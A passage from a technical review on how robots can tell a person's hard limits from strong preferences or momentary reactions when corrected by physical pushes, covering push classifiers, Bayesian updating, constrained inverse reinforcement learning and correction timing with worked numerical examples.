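When the robot classifies a push as "guide", it multiplies the inferred displacement by a smooth function, 64ξ³(1 − ξ)³, where ξ runs from 0 to 1 along the bent stretch of the path. If the inferred displacement is 10 centimetres, the path moves by 10 centimetres in the middle of the stretch, 4.2 centimetres a quarter of the way along and nothing at either end. The rest of the path doesn't change, so the robot will carry tomorrow's cup over the laptop again, as it would with the path-bending method described earlier.

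"Yield" comes closest to a limit because the planner has to avoid the enlarged zone. But the zone surrounds the work area rather than any object the person had in mind, and Song and colleagues describe no rule for keeping it enlarged after the job ends. "Switch" lasts longer than the other responses because the planner records the new target, but it changes what the robot does next rather than how it carries things. None of the five classes changes a weight, so none stores a lasting preference.

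### How well the robot sorted the pushes

Song and colleagues recorded 500 episodes on a seven-jointed arm, covering 100 planned motions in varied layouts. They set aside 15% of the motions for testing, along with all the episodes from those motions. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's pushes that the network identified with the share of pushes it assigned to that class correctly. A perfect score is 1.

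The average over the five classes was 0.904, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.922. "Switch" scored highest at 0.951, followed by "slow" at 0.926, "stop" at 0.901, "yield" at 0.879 and "guide" at 0.862. The network often confused "yield" and "guide" because people push the arm sideways for both.

This confusion matters for the laptop, since "yield" is the class nearest to a limit and "guide" leaves nothing behind. The researchers also trained the network with fewer features, and the results suggest what helps to separate the two:

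| Features available to the network | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Motion and force | 0.583 |
| Also the distance to the hemisphere's boundary | 0.712 |
| Also how the push lines up with the way out and the targets | 0.841 |
| Also the part of the arm touched and the planner's uncertainty | 0.904 |

With motion and force alone, the network could barely tell the two sideways pushes apart. It improved once it also had the distance to a boundary that the designers had drawn. That distance would help the robot recognize a push that meant "keep out of there" only if the designers had already drawn a boundary around the laptop. The owner needs the robot to discover limits nobody told it about, but the classifier is therefore probably better at recognizing pushes that concern zones it already has.

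The axes that follow the motion helped in 250 further episodes with rearranged layouts, where the average score was 0.871. A version that used fixed room coordinates fell from 0.889 in familiar layouts to 0.614 in new ones, and training it on shifted and rotated copies of the data raised its score in new layouts only to 0.753. Song and colleagues also demonstrated the whole system on a real disassembly job, but they didn't report success rates or compare it with other robots.

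### A probability for each meaning

The same approach could work with classes that match what people mean. The robot would treat the meaning of each push as a hidden type z, which is a limit, a preference or a momentary reaction, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(z | u, c) ∝ P(u | z, c) × P(z | c)

Here u is the push and c is the context, such as where the arm was and what it was carrying. To get P(u | z, c) for a limit, the robot averages over the limits the person might have, counting likelier ones more. For a preference, it averages in the same way over the sets of preference weights the person might have. The averaging matters because a push that only a very unlikely limit could explain shouldn't add much support for the limit reading.

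The earlier views are special cases of this one. If the designer gives momentary reactions a prior probability of 1, the robot absorbs every push and learns nothing from it. A prior of 1 on preferences gives the approach of Losey and colleagues, and a prior of 1 on limits gives that of Xie and colleagues. No push can change a prior of 1, so none of these robots can discover that it has assigned a push to the wrong type. Bobu and colleagues come closer to the general model by using two types, one for pushes that the robot's features explain and one for the rest.

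Suppose the robot carries a full cup over the laptop and the owner pushes it firmly sideways. With invented numbers, 20% of pushes in her home express limits, 50% express preferences and 30% are momentary reactions, such as when her hand is in the way. The probability of a push like this one is 0.6 if she has a limit, 0.2 if she has a preference and 0.3 if she is reacting momentarily. Multiplying gives 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09, and dividing each by their total, 0.31, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The next day the robot takes the same path, and she pushes it again at the same place.

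| | Limit | Preference | Momentary reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the first push | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After the first push | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood of the second push | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| After the second push | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

One push tells the robot very little about what the person meant. After a second, the robot can practically rule out a momentary reaction, because her hand is unlikely to be in the same place at the same moment on both days. But people with limits and people with preferences would both push again if the robot hadn't changed its path, so the second push only raises the odds of a limit against a preference from 6:5 to 9:5.

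Even that lead for the limit depends on the first push. If people with preferences push just as firmly as people with limits, so that both likelihoods are 0.6, the robot would assign 62% to a preference and 37% to a limit. The robot can more safely rule out a momentary reaction, but not always. If the owner usually types at that desk, the chance of finding her hand there again might be 0.5 rather than 0.05, and a momentary reaction would still have a probability of 21% after the second push.

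The calculation also assumes that she pushed for the same reason both times. If she was freeing her hand on Monday and protecting the laptop on Tuesday, the robot needs a separate type for each push and a way to carry over only the information that still holds from one push to the next. The second push is informative because the robot hadn't changed its path. If it had gone around the laptop after the first push, she would have had no reason to push again, whatever the reason for her first push.

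A network like the one in *TATIC* could supply these probabilities. That network's own probabilities were fairly reliable, with its confidence differing from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. But a network's probabilities reflect how common each type of push was in its training data. If the researchers had collected equal numbers of the three types, a perfectly trained network would give the first push 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27. To get back to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, the robot must multiply these figures by how common each type is in the owner's home, then rescale them to add up to 1. Researchers who ask volunteers for a fixed number of pushes of each type can't learn those frequencies from their own data.

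*TATIC* acts on whichever class ranks highest, however narrow its lead. A robot that did the same here would impose a limit after one push, with a 61% chance of being wrong. Whether it should depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

### Purposes that are not on the list

The network's five probabilities always add up to 1, so a push with some other purpose still gets one of the five labels. Song and colleagues name this fixed list of purposes as a limitation. A robot could first use the classifiers described earlier to screen out accidental contact, but a deliberate push can also have a purpose the designer never considered.

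Researchers haven't agreed even on how to classify touches by their physical form. *Towards Human Haptic Gesture Interpretation for Robotic Systems* (Bianchini, Verma and Salisbury, 2020) described a "glaring lack of a standard" and proposed four classes. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that other lists have as many as 30 classes. It used three: a single tap, a push and a grab. Its two best networks recognized them with over 95% accuracy using only the sensors in the robot's joints. But this list doesn't distinguish a shove to save a laptop from a shove to free a hand, since both are pushes.

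The robot could instead describe the push in a sentence. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a language model chooses the robot's motions from a description of the scene. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the motion the person wanted, and the system can put that estimate into words and add them to the language model's later instructions. Words can express far more than five classes, but the researchers have only a proof of concept from a partly simulated experiment. The sentence is also based on the corrected motion, which might justify "the person moved the cup to the left", but "never carry liquid over the laptop" would need other evidence.

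Another approach is to replace the classes with a scale. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) describes an automated system that shares control of a motion with a person. The system estimates the person's stubbornness from the force they apply, and gives up more of its own plan as the estimate rises. In one run, the person stopped applying force after passing an obstacle, and about a second and a half later the system was following its own plan again. With a scale, the robot doesn't have to treat a half-hearted push the same as a determined one. But a person whose hand is trapped under the robot's arm may score highest on the scale, even though they want no lasting change to the robot's behavior.

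The three-type model has a similar problem when a single push expresses both a limit and a preference. The robot could handle this by estimating a separate probability for each meaning, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. It would then need examples of pushes that people made for more than one reason.

### People who push differently

*TATIC* doesn't adapt to individual people, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't report how many people pushed the arm, or whether the test included anyone whose pushes weren't in the training data. The score of 0.904 may therefore overstate how well it would work for new people.

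Sinico, Boschetti and Neto (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a network to recognize digits that people drew with a finger on a pad attached to a robot. A network trained on one person recognized 99% of that person's digits but only 46% of a new user's. With the same amount of data from three people, accuracy for a new user rose to 92%. This is encouraging for training on varied users, but these users had all learned to draw each digit the same way, and people have no agreed way to push a robot when they mean "never".

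People also differ in what makes them step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. One experienced operator stepped in because the robot was taking an inefficient route, and said afterwards that it might have recovered without help. One novice began to intervene sooner after seeing the robot struggle. A robot that learned the likelihoods from one group could therefore misread the other, and the likelihoods may change even for one person with practice.

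*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) shows how these differences can blur the types. The researchers inferred from people's interventions which situations each supervisor considered safe. Some of the resulting safe sets made the robots begin their avoidance turns early and gradually. The researchers suspected that these supervisors liked motions that were easy to read, so a model meant to record a limit had apparently recorded a preference as well.

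### Finding out what people really meant

Researchers need correctly labelled pushes to train or test a classifier. No published study appears to have labelled pushes as limits, preferences and momentary reactions and then tested whether a robot could recover the labels. Song and colleagues don't report how they labelled theirs. If experimenters ask a volunteer for a "yield" push, the network learns how people act when asked to yield, which may differ from how they act when a robot is moving a cup of coffee towards their laptop.

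The closest experiment involved pairs of people, not a person and a robot. In *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation*, Rysbek, Oh and colleagues (2023) had 16 people form 24 pairs and carry a tray to one of three places. Before each trial, the researchers privately gave each person a hard goal, a soft goal or no goal. Someone with a hard goal had to reach it and bring their partner along, while someone with a soft goal could give it up. The partners were not allowed to talk, gesture or make eye contact, so they had to negotiate through the tray.

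People's commitment to their goals affected the negotiation. Pairs settled on a direction faster when one person had a hard goal and the partner had no goal or the same one than when two soft goals conflicted. But the researchers tested only whether the forces revealed where a person was heading, not whether they revealed if the goal was hard or soft. Telling hard goals from soft ones would have been difficult, because some people gave up a soft goal too easily and others fought too hard for it.

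In *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation*, Rysbek, Oh and Žefran (2023) used data from this experiment to train classifiers, again to recognize direction. They concede that their classifier can't judge the strength of a person's intent. People with soft goals didn't always head for the place they had been given, so the researchers relabelled the data using the forces, and video when the forces were ambiguous. Even then, 8 of the 11 errors they examined came from wrong labels rather than the classifier. They describe real intent in this kind of task as "next to impossible to establish".

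People can struggle with this too. In *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (Rysbek, Li and colleagues, 2023), ten people carried the tray with a robot arm instead of a human partner. The robot had a hard goal in 90 trials and got the tray there in 78 of them. Eight trials ended in a safety stop, and in the other four the tray went somewhere else. The researchers suggest that these people may not have noticed the conflict, or may have taken a weak pull to mean that the robot's goal was soft. In the earlier experiment, some people had also failed to notice that a human partner had a hard goal.

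A hard goal is a place to reach rather than a limit on how to get there, and having no goal differs from reacting to a passing event. Researchers could still adapt the method to the cup and the laptop by privately telling some volunteers to protect the laptop no matter what, telling others to protect it if convenient, and putting something in a third group's way. The labels would then be clear, but they would describe what the researchers asked people to want.

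A robot's classifications can also be tested without labels. Wang and Fitzgerald couldn't observe what their participants valued, so they tested whether their method could infer a person's goal and predict when that person would make a correction. A robot that classed a push as a momentary reaction could be tested similarly, since it should predict no push on the same path the next day. Predicting repeat pushes would do little to separate limits from preferences, because both give people a reason to push again.

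A robot could also learn the types of push without labels. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that methods for learning constraints usually require researchers to separate the task from safety in advance, either by supplying the task's reward or by collecting a different kind of label for each. It instead treats people's choices between behaviours as an unknown mixture of several aims. A robot could treat pushes the same way, but it would have to find the differences between limits and preferences from the data alone.

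## Whether a limit can be distinguished from a strong preference

A robot can tell a limit from a preference only if people push it differently for each, and often they don't. A preference with a large enough weight makes the robot move exactly as a limit would, so its owner has no reason to push it differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot chooses a clearance d between 0 and 20 centimetres. At 0 the cup takes the straight path over the laptop, and at 20 it passes well clear. Each centimetre of clearance lengthens the detour and costs c. If the owner has a limit, d must be 20. If she has a preference, every centimetre short of 20 costs a further w, and the robot looks for the clearance that minimizes

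c·d + w(20 − d)

An extra centimetre adds c and saves w. The robot therefore goes all the way to 20 if w is larger than c, and stays at 0 if w is smaller. With w = 5, the results are:

| Cost per centimetre of detour | Total cost at 0 cm | Total cost at 20 cm | Robot with the preference | Robot with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (clear desk) | 100 | 20 | Keeps 20 cm | Keeps 20 cm |
| c = 8 (desk covered in books) | 100 | 160 | Goes straight over the laptop | Keeps 20 cm |

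Whether owners have a hard limit or a strong preference, they will push a straying arm back to 20 centimetres when the desk is clear. If the robot has only been corrected on a clear desk, those corrections can't determine what it should do once books are put there.

Real people are less consistent than this, so pushes on a clear desk may carry a little information. Suppose the cup is about to pass at 10 centimetres and the owner can push it out to 20 or leave it alone. If she has the preference, pushing on a clear desk gains her 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 points. If every 20 points multiply the odds of a push by about 2.7, she pushes 88% of the time. An owner with a limit almost always pushes, so a push favours the limit by only 1.14 to 1. On the crowded desk, the owner with the preference would lose 30 points by pushing, so she pushes only 18% of the time. A push there favours the limit by 5.5 to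 1, which is as much evidence as about 13 pushes on the clear desk.

Even that push only counts against a preference of about 5. Someone with w = 50 would also push the cup away from the laptop on the crowded desk. Each push suggests that w is larger than the current c, which raises the lower bound on w, but no number of pushes can show that w is infinite. A limit is easier to rule out, because an owner who deliberately lets the cup cross the laptop presumably doesn't have one.

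### How a penalty can imitate a limit

This is not a quirk of the example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, in cases where the person is also obeying constraints. Like Pronovost and colleagues, they describe behaviour by how often it leads to each action in each situation, here written μ. The person chooses μ to

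maximize r·μ − f(μ), subject to Ψ·μ ≤ b

Here r lists the rewards and Ψ lists how much each action counts against the limit. The budget b is the most that the person lets her actions count against the limit, on average. The term f usually favours variety, which makes her noisily rational, like the people in the earlier models.

The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some way of behaving stays strictly within the constraints. It also assumes that f is strictly convex, so two different ways of behaving can't both be optimal. Under these assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for some penalty weights λ, the person's behaviour is optimal for the reward r − Ψλ with no safety constraint.

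The idea is to replace the limit with a weighted penalty on whatever counts against it. If the weight is too low, the person exceeds the limit, so the weight has to rise until she just stays within it. Slater's condition guarantees that a finite weight does this and that the best score at that weight equals the best score under the limit. Her behaviour under the limit is therefore optimal at that weight, and because f is strictly convex, it is the only optimum. The clearance example has no strictly convex f, so at a weight of exactly 1 every clearance ties on the clear desk. Any higher weight makes the robot keep 20 centimetres.

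The penalty that would reproduce the effect of a limit depends on the circumstances. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a choice between two actions, which we can apply to the desk by supposing that the owner carries the cups herself. A shortcut near the laptop is worth v more to her than the way round, and with no limit she takes it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With v = 2, that is 88% of the time. If she allows herself the shortcut on at most three trips in four, she takes it 75% of the time instead. A robot that ignores the limit can explain this exactly by concluding that the shortcut is worth only 1.1 more than the way round, as if she attached a penalty of 0.9 to going near the laptop.

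The robot's penalty of 0.9 is right only for the circumstances in which the robot learned it. If she is in a hurry and the shortcut is worth 4, she still takes it 75% of the time because of her limit, but the robot subtracts the penalty and predicts 96%. If she is not in a hurry but buys a cup with a lid and drops the limit, she will take the shortcut 88% of the time, while the robot still predicts 75%.

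Even a robot that knows about the limit can't work out how much she likes the shortcut, since any value from 1.1 upwards would lead to the same 75%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is sure to carry over to slightly different dynamics (the rules by which actions change the situation), and to every setting of the limits, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The result also assumes that the person is optimizing some reward the robot can represent, and that f becomes infinitely steep as behaviour approaches the edge of what the dynamics allow. They prove the result by finding two other sets of dynamics, as close to the original as one likes, and showing that only the true reward plus a constant gives the right behaviour in both.

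A designer can avoid this problem by building the reward only from features that can't reproduce the limit's effect. The researchers tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares with two restricted zones. Their learners either accounted for the limits or didn't, and could assign rewards either to the 20 outer squares or to all 36. The table shows how far each learner's score fell short of the expert's best behaviour.

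| Learner | Limits in place | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the limits, outer squares only | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Knew the limits, all squares | Practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignored the limits, outer squares only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored the limits, all squares | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Among the learners that ignored the limits, the more flexible one fitted the original situation better but did worse when the situation changed. A good fit to past pushes is therefore weak evidence that a robot has interpreted them correctly. The robot at the desk also faces a harder problem than any of these learners, because nobody has told it whether there is a limit at all.

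The equivalence doesn't cover a limit of "never", because a budget of zero leaves no room to spare. If people choose noisily, no finite penalty makes the probability of the shortcut exactly zero, so a limit of "never" does differ in principle from a strong preference. But if the shortcut is worth 2 and the penalty is 10, the person takes it about once in 3,000 trips, and a robot would have to watch thousands of trips to notice the difference.

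### Assuming that the robot already knows the preferences

Research on constraint inference mostly avoids the problem by giving the robot the person's reward function and asking it to find only the limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person picks an allowed path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp R(ξ) / Z(C)

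where Z(C) adds up exp R over all the paths that the set of constraints C allows. Banning a path removes it from the sum and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that bans the most tempting paths without banning any that the person took.

In the earlier example, before any push, the straight path had a reward of −4, the path behind the laptop −6 and the path along the edge −7. Someone with those rewards and no limit would go behind the laptop 11% of the time, compared with 73% if the space above the laptop were off limits. After watching the owner go behind the laptop three times, the robot favours a limit over no limit by about 260 to 1.

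That is evidence that she has some wish about the laptop that the reward function lacks, but the wish need not be a limit. Suppose she has a preference that takes 5 points off the straight path. She would go behind the laptop 71% of the time, and three trips would favour the limit over the preference by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 65 trips. The method can identify limits confidently only because it assumes that the robot already knows every preference.

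Banning the edge as well would make the three trips even more probable. Without a stopping rule, the method would ban everything the person hadn't done, so Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when another one barely improves the fit. In a simulated grid, this recovered the important constraints but missed a ban on a diagonal move that led away from the goal. Nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed, and behaviour reveals a limit only when the person has some reason to break it.

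They also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned the reward from people crossing the room without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle, but it also marked three squares that were not part of it. A household robot could similarly learn what its owner likes at an empty desk, then look for changes when a laptop appears. But those changes could come from a limit or from her preferences about the laptop, and the comparison wouldn't show which.

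The method needs every demonstration to respect the limit, because it can't ban anything a person has done even once. Gaurav and colleagues relax this requirement in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, which also takes the reward as given. Their constraints only have to hold on average, so a person may exceed the limit on some occasions if she stays far enough below it on others. They call these soft constraints, but unlike a preference, the limit stays the same however much the person would gain by exceeding it.

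Learning the rewards and the constraints together is much harder. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem relatively unexplored and point out that infinitely many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. The methods they describe use added assumptions to choose among these combinations. Liu and Zhu, for example, assume that both the reward and the constraint are weighted sums of features, which lets them prove that each reward goes with a single constraint. Jang and colleagues learn one overall reward, explain as much of it as they can with features the designer has chosen for the task, and treat the remainder as the constraint. If those features describe carrying cups but not laptops, this method would treat a mild preference about the laptop as a constraint, just as it would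 a hard limit.

### Watching several tasks

A limit should hold for every task a person does at the same desk. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this idea, with the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The method generates paths that would have better met the person's objective than the one she took. If she could have taken such a path and didn't, it must pass through something forbidden.

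One task often leaves several possible limits. If an easier path for the coffee crosses both a notebook and the laptop, either could be off limits. If the owner later carries a full glass over the notebook to reach the window, only the laptop remains a candidate. This inference assumes that any easier path she avoided was unsafe, so it would also be wrong if she avoided the path because of a preference the robot didn't know about.

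*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes learning as a game between two players. For each task, one player looks for the behaviour that earns the most without breaking the proposed constraint. The other looks for a single constraint, shared by all the tasks, that penalizes those behaviours heavily while allowing everything the expert did. With only one task, the second player can do well by banning everything the expert didn't do. Further tasks take the expert to more places, which makes such a sweeping ban impossible.

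Observing several tasks also helps to separate limits from preferences. Suppose the owner has three tasks, in which each centimetre of detour carries a penalty of 1, 3 and 8. If she has a limit, she keeps 20 centimetres from the laptop in all three. If she has a preference with a weight of 5, she keeps that distance in the first two and goes straight over the laptop in the third. Kim and colleagues consider only constraints that the expert respected in every task, so the third task would rule out the supposed limit. Three hundred tasks with penalties below 5 would not have ruled it out, because additional tasks help only if they give her a stronger reason to cross the laptop than the earlier ones did.

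The shortcut example suggests why the game uses a separate penalty for each task. A penalty of 0.9 reproduced the owner's behaviour when the shortcut was worth 2, but the penalty had to be 2.9 when the shortcut was worth 4. No single penalty fits both cases, although a single budget does. Kim and colleagues note that using separate penalties exempts their method from an impossibility result by Lindner and colleagues, and that simply running inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data wouldn't be enough.

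To identify a constraint exactly, however, they need as many different expert behaviours as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must restrict every one of those behaviours. A desk divided into 100 positions with four possible moves would require 400. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove a weaker result for the single-task version: a robot trained with the learned constraint can get at least as much reward as the expert while violating the true constraint hardly any more than she does. This helps with the task the robot has watched, but it doesn't guarantee the right choice on a desk covered in books.

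All this still requires the robot to know the reward for each task. According to Liu and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues remove that requirement by treating only mixtures of demonstrated behaviours as safe. If the constraint caps the average values of features, and every demonstration stays within the cap, any mixture of them does too, whatever the people were trying to achieve. But the robot must treat everything else as forbidden, so if the owner kept 20 centimetres away in every demonstration because the desk was clear, the robot will never go closer, even if she wouldn't mind. Kim and colleagues also object that a robot restricted to replaying old behaviour may do very badly at a new task.

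A robot can also identify a real limit and still apply it wrongly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. Which states make failure inevitable depends on how the demonstrating machine moves. If an arm moving towards the laptop at half a metre per second needs 5 centimetres to stop, the constraint learned from it will include those 5 centimetres. A heavier arm that needs 20 centimetres could obey the same constraint and still end up over the keyboard, while an arm that stops in a shorter distance would stay farther away than necessary.

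### When the difference can be ignored

If the robot always carries the same cup across the same clear desk, a weight of 5 serves the owner as well as a limit does. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth went further in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), arguing that separate machinery for learning constraints is often unnecessary. Constraint inference normally adjusts a cost function, a multiplier that sets how much that cost counts, and the robot's behaviour. But if the robot may multiply its cost function by any positive number, it can include the multiplier in the cost function. That leaves only the cost function and the behaviour to adjust, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

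The experiments used five simulated machines, including a walking robot and an inverted pendulum, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. Even the basic version of inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits less often than a standard constraint-learning method on nearly every summary measure. With some refinements, it also earned significantly more reward before its first violation. This shows that a robot can reproduce safe behaviour in a fixed task without keeping constraints separate. The comparison can't establish that learning a penalty is always better, because results varied a lot between runs and the two methods used different algorithms to train the robot's behaviour.

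Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that penalties are easier to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for constraints, or 100 times at γ = 0.9, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. But the penalties failed when circumstances changed. In four grid worlds, they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made the movements less predictable. Robots with learned penalties entered the forbidden squares, while robots with learned constraints learned to stay out and came close to the expert's reward.

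The guarantee behind this result covers only hard limits, and only places that are off limits in both the old and the new situation. Also, the experts in the experiments actually had limits. If they had held preferences instead, the robots with constraints would have been the ones to get the new situations wrong, by refusing trades the experts would have accepted.

Hugessen and colleagues argue that a robot loses nothing by learning a penalty, because it can later use the same function as a constraint if it recalculates the penalty's weight for each new task. This largely resolves their disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who carried the old penalty over unchanged. In the clearance example, both groups could agree that the learned function is "centimetres short of 20". On the crowded desk, a robot that keeps the old weight of 5 will go over the laptop, and one that sets a new weight above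 8 will go round it. But the robot should set a new weight only if the owner has a limit. If she has a preference, 5 is still the right weight. The learned function is the same in both cases, so the robot needs other evidence to decide whether to change the weight.

### Evidence from higher stakes

That evidence has to come from situations in which a limit and a preference require different behaviour. Some researchers let the learner choose what to observe next. Yue and colleagues cite their earlier work on exploring efficiently to infer constraints, and Kim and colleagues mention a method by Amin and colleagues in which the robot can choose tasks or query the expert. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Subramanian and colleagues that estimates how confident the robot can be in a constraint, which helps a designer decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

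For the cup and the laptop, the robot could look for occasions when the detour carries a penalty of 1, 2, 4 and then 8 per centimetre. An owner with a preference of 5 would insist on the detour three times and give way at 8, so the robot would know that w lies between 4 and 8. An owner with a limit would insist every time. The robot could stop once she had insisted at a penalty higher than any it expected to meet, because a limit and a very strong preference would then lead to the same behaviour.

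It doesn't have to carry coffee over the laptop to find out. On the crowded desk, it can keep its 20 centimetres and see whether she pushes it *towards* the laptop. With the numbers used earlier, an owner with the preference would gain 30 points by pushing the cup 10 centimetres closer, and would do so 82% of the time. An owner with a limit would leave it alone. In this model, her silence favours a limit by 5.5 to 1, exactly as much as a push away from the laptop would have done, and the cup stays clear of the keyboard. (The robot could also ask her directly whether she would accept the trade.)

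In a real home, her silence would be weaker evidence than this, because she may not be watching or may not think a better route is worth the effort of a push. The detour must also matter to her. If it only uses more of the robot's battery, she has no reason to shorten it, so her patience isn't evidence of how she feels about the laptop. It would be better to watch what she does when the detour delays coffee she is waiting for.

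Stakes also change without any planned test, as books pile up and people run late. To learn from these changes, the robot would have to record with each push how long the available detour was and what it was carrying. The updates described earlier change a weight or a boundary but don't keep this record, so a robot using them couldn't later tell whether its owner had ever insisted on the detour when it inconvenienced her.

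## What the timing of a push reveals

A robot can record when a push begins as easily as where it lands, and the timing may carry information that the displacement doesn't. For example, an owner who never wants a cup carried over her laptop may push as soon as she suspects the arm will do it. If she would merely like more room between the two, she may wait to see whether the arm turns away by itself. If her hand is in the way, the timing depends on her hand, not the laptop. All three pushes could move the arm equally far but start at different points on its path.

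Research on how long people take to choose makes this plausible. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. In the version that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses, the evidence grows at an average rate of

μ = r(X₁) − r(X₂)

which is the difference in reward between the two options. People therefore decide faster when they care more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites evidence from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that response times help to identify preferences that choices alone leave uncertain.

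The differences in decision time shrink as wishes get stronger. With thresholds at +1 and −1 and one unit of noise per second, the average decision takes tanh(μ)/μ seconds, which is 0.76 seconds for a mild preference (μ = 1), 0.20 for a strong one (μ = 5) and 0.02 for a limit (μ = 50). A mild preference stands out from a strong one, but a strong preference and a limit can differ by at most a fifth of a second. The time a robot observes also includes how long the person takes to understand the situation and reach for the arm, which could easily vary by more than that. And in a choice experiment, timing starts when the options appear, whereas at the desk nobody knows when the owner noticed the cup.

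### Predicting when people will push

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues used real corrections to test what timing adds. Their data came from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes of the matching colour. People corrected the arm in 3,585 of the 7,435 episodes. The researchers asked which features of the arm's motion prompt people to step in, whether timing helps a robot infer the goal when a correction starts, and whether timing makes the inferred goal more precise once the correction ends.

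They calculated seven features at every moment of the motion:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expected velocity | How well the arm's direction matches a smooth, natural path to the goal |
| Expected position | How far the arm is from where that path would take it next |
| Directness | How well the arm's direction matches a straight line to the goal |
| Consistency | How well its direction matches its direction a moment earlier |
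| Legibility | How clearly the motion so far shows which goal the arm is heading for |
| Progress | How far the arm still is from the goal |
| Optimality | How much the efficiency of the whole path has changed since the previous moment |

A transformer, a neural network that can relate each moment in a sequence to the others, uses these features to estimate the probability that a person will have stepped in by each moment. The increase from one moment to the next is the probability that a correction starts then. The seven features together predicted corrections better than optimality alone, which represents the usual assumption that people are noisily rational. No single feature was essential. When the data excluded corrections from the last tenth of the motion, leaving out the distance to the goal even improved the predictions, so people apparently responded more to how the arm was moving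 than to how far it had left.

To infer the goal, the robot considers every point on a one-centimetre grid and asks how likely the person would have been to step in at that moment if the goal were there. It combines the answer with the spatial evidence:

P(g | t, s) ∝ P(t | g)^0.8 × P(s | g)^0.2

Here g is a possible goal, t is the moment of the correction and s is the spatial evidence. At the start of a correction, s is the place where the person grasped the gripper and the direction in which they first moved it. The researchers chose the exponents by trying several values. For corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, timing and location together identified the goal better than either did alone. When the researchers included the latest corrections, the combination did worse than location alone. Once the person had let go of the gripper, timing added nothing,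 because people usually let go very close to the goal.

In that last test, Wang and colleagues use "precise task constraints" to mean the gripper positions from which a shape will fall into its hole, which they estimated from 100,000 simulated drops for each shape. These aren't limits like "never over the laptop", so the result doesn't show that timing is useless for learning limits. Wang and colleagues expect timing to be more useful in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less about the goal. The desk is such a task, since the place where the owner lets go of the arm doesn't show what she was protecting or how firmly.

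### Whether things get worse before a push

Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 corrections from this data that began in the first 90% of the motion. These were only about a quarter of the total, so most corrections began in the last tenth. Waiting makes sense when the main risk is that a shape ends up in the wrong place, but on the desk, the cup might already be past the laptop by that point in the motion.

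Their network learns a value V for each moment of a motion from pairs in which one moment is supposed to be better than the other:

P(a is better than b) = Φ( (V(a) − V(b)) / σ )

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution, and σ is the amount of noise. Some pairs compare the corrected path with the robot's planned path, either as wholes or at 30 matching points. Others come from the motion before the push, and these depend on a hypothesis about why people step in. Under the falling-value hypothesis, each moment is worse than the one before until the person steps in. Under the peak-then-drop hypothesis, the robot's motion improves for a while and then gets worse. The peak can't be observed, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and retraining the network.

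The researchers tested how well the learned values identified the person's goal and predicted the time left before a push. The table shows averages from the runs the researchers used to choose their settings. The goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred probabilities and the target, which is zero when the two match.

| Source of the pairs | Error in the goal | Error in the forecast |
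|---|---|---|
| After the push, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.119 s |
| After the push, matching points | 0.073 | 1.182 s |
| Before the push, falling value | 0.159 | 0.938 s |
| Before the push, peak then drop | 0.239 | 1.109 s |

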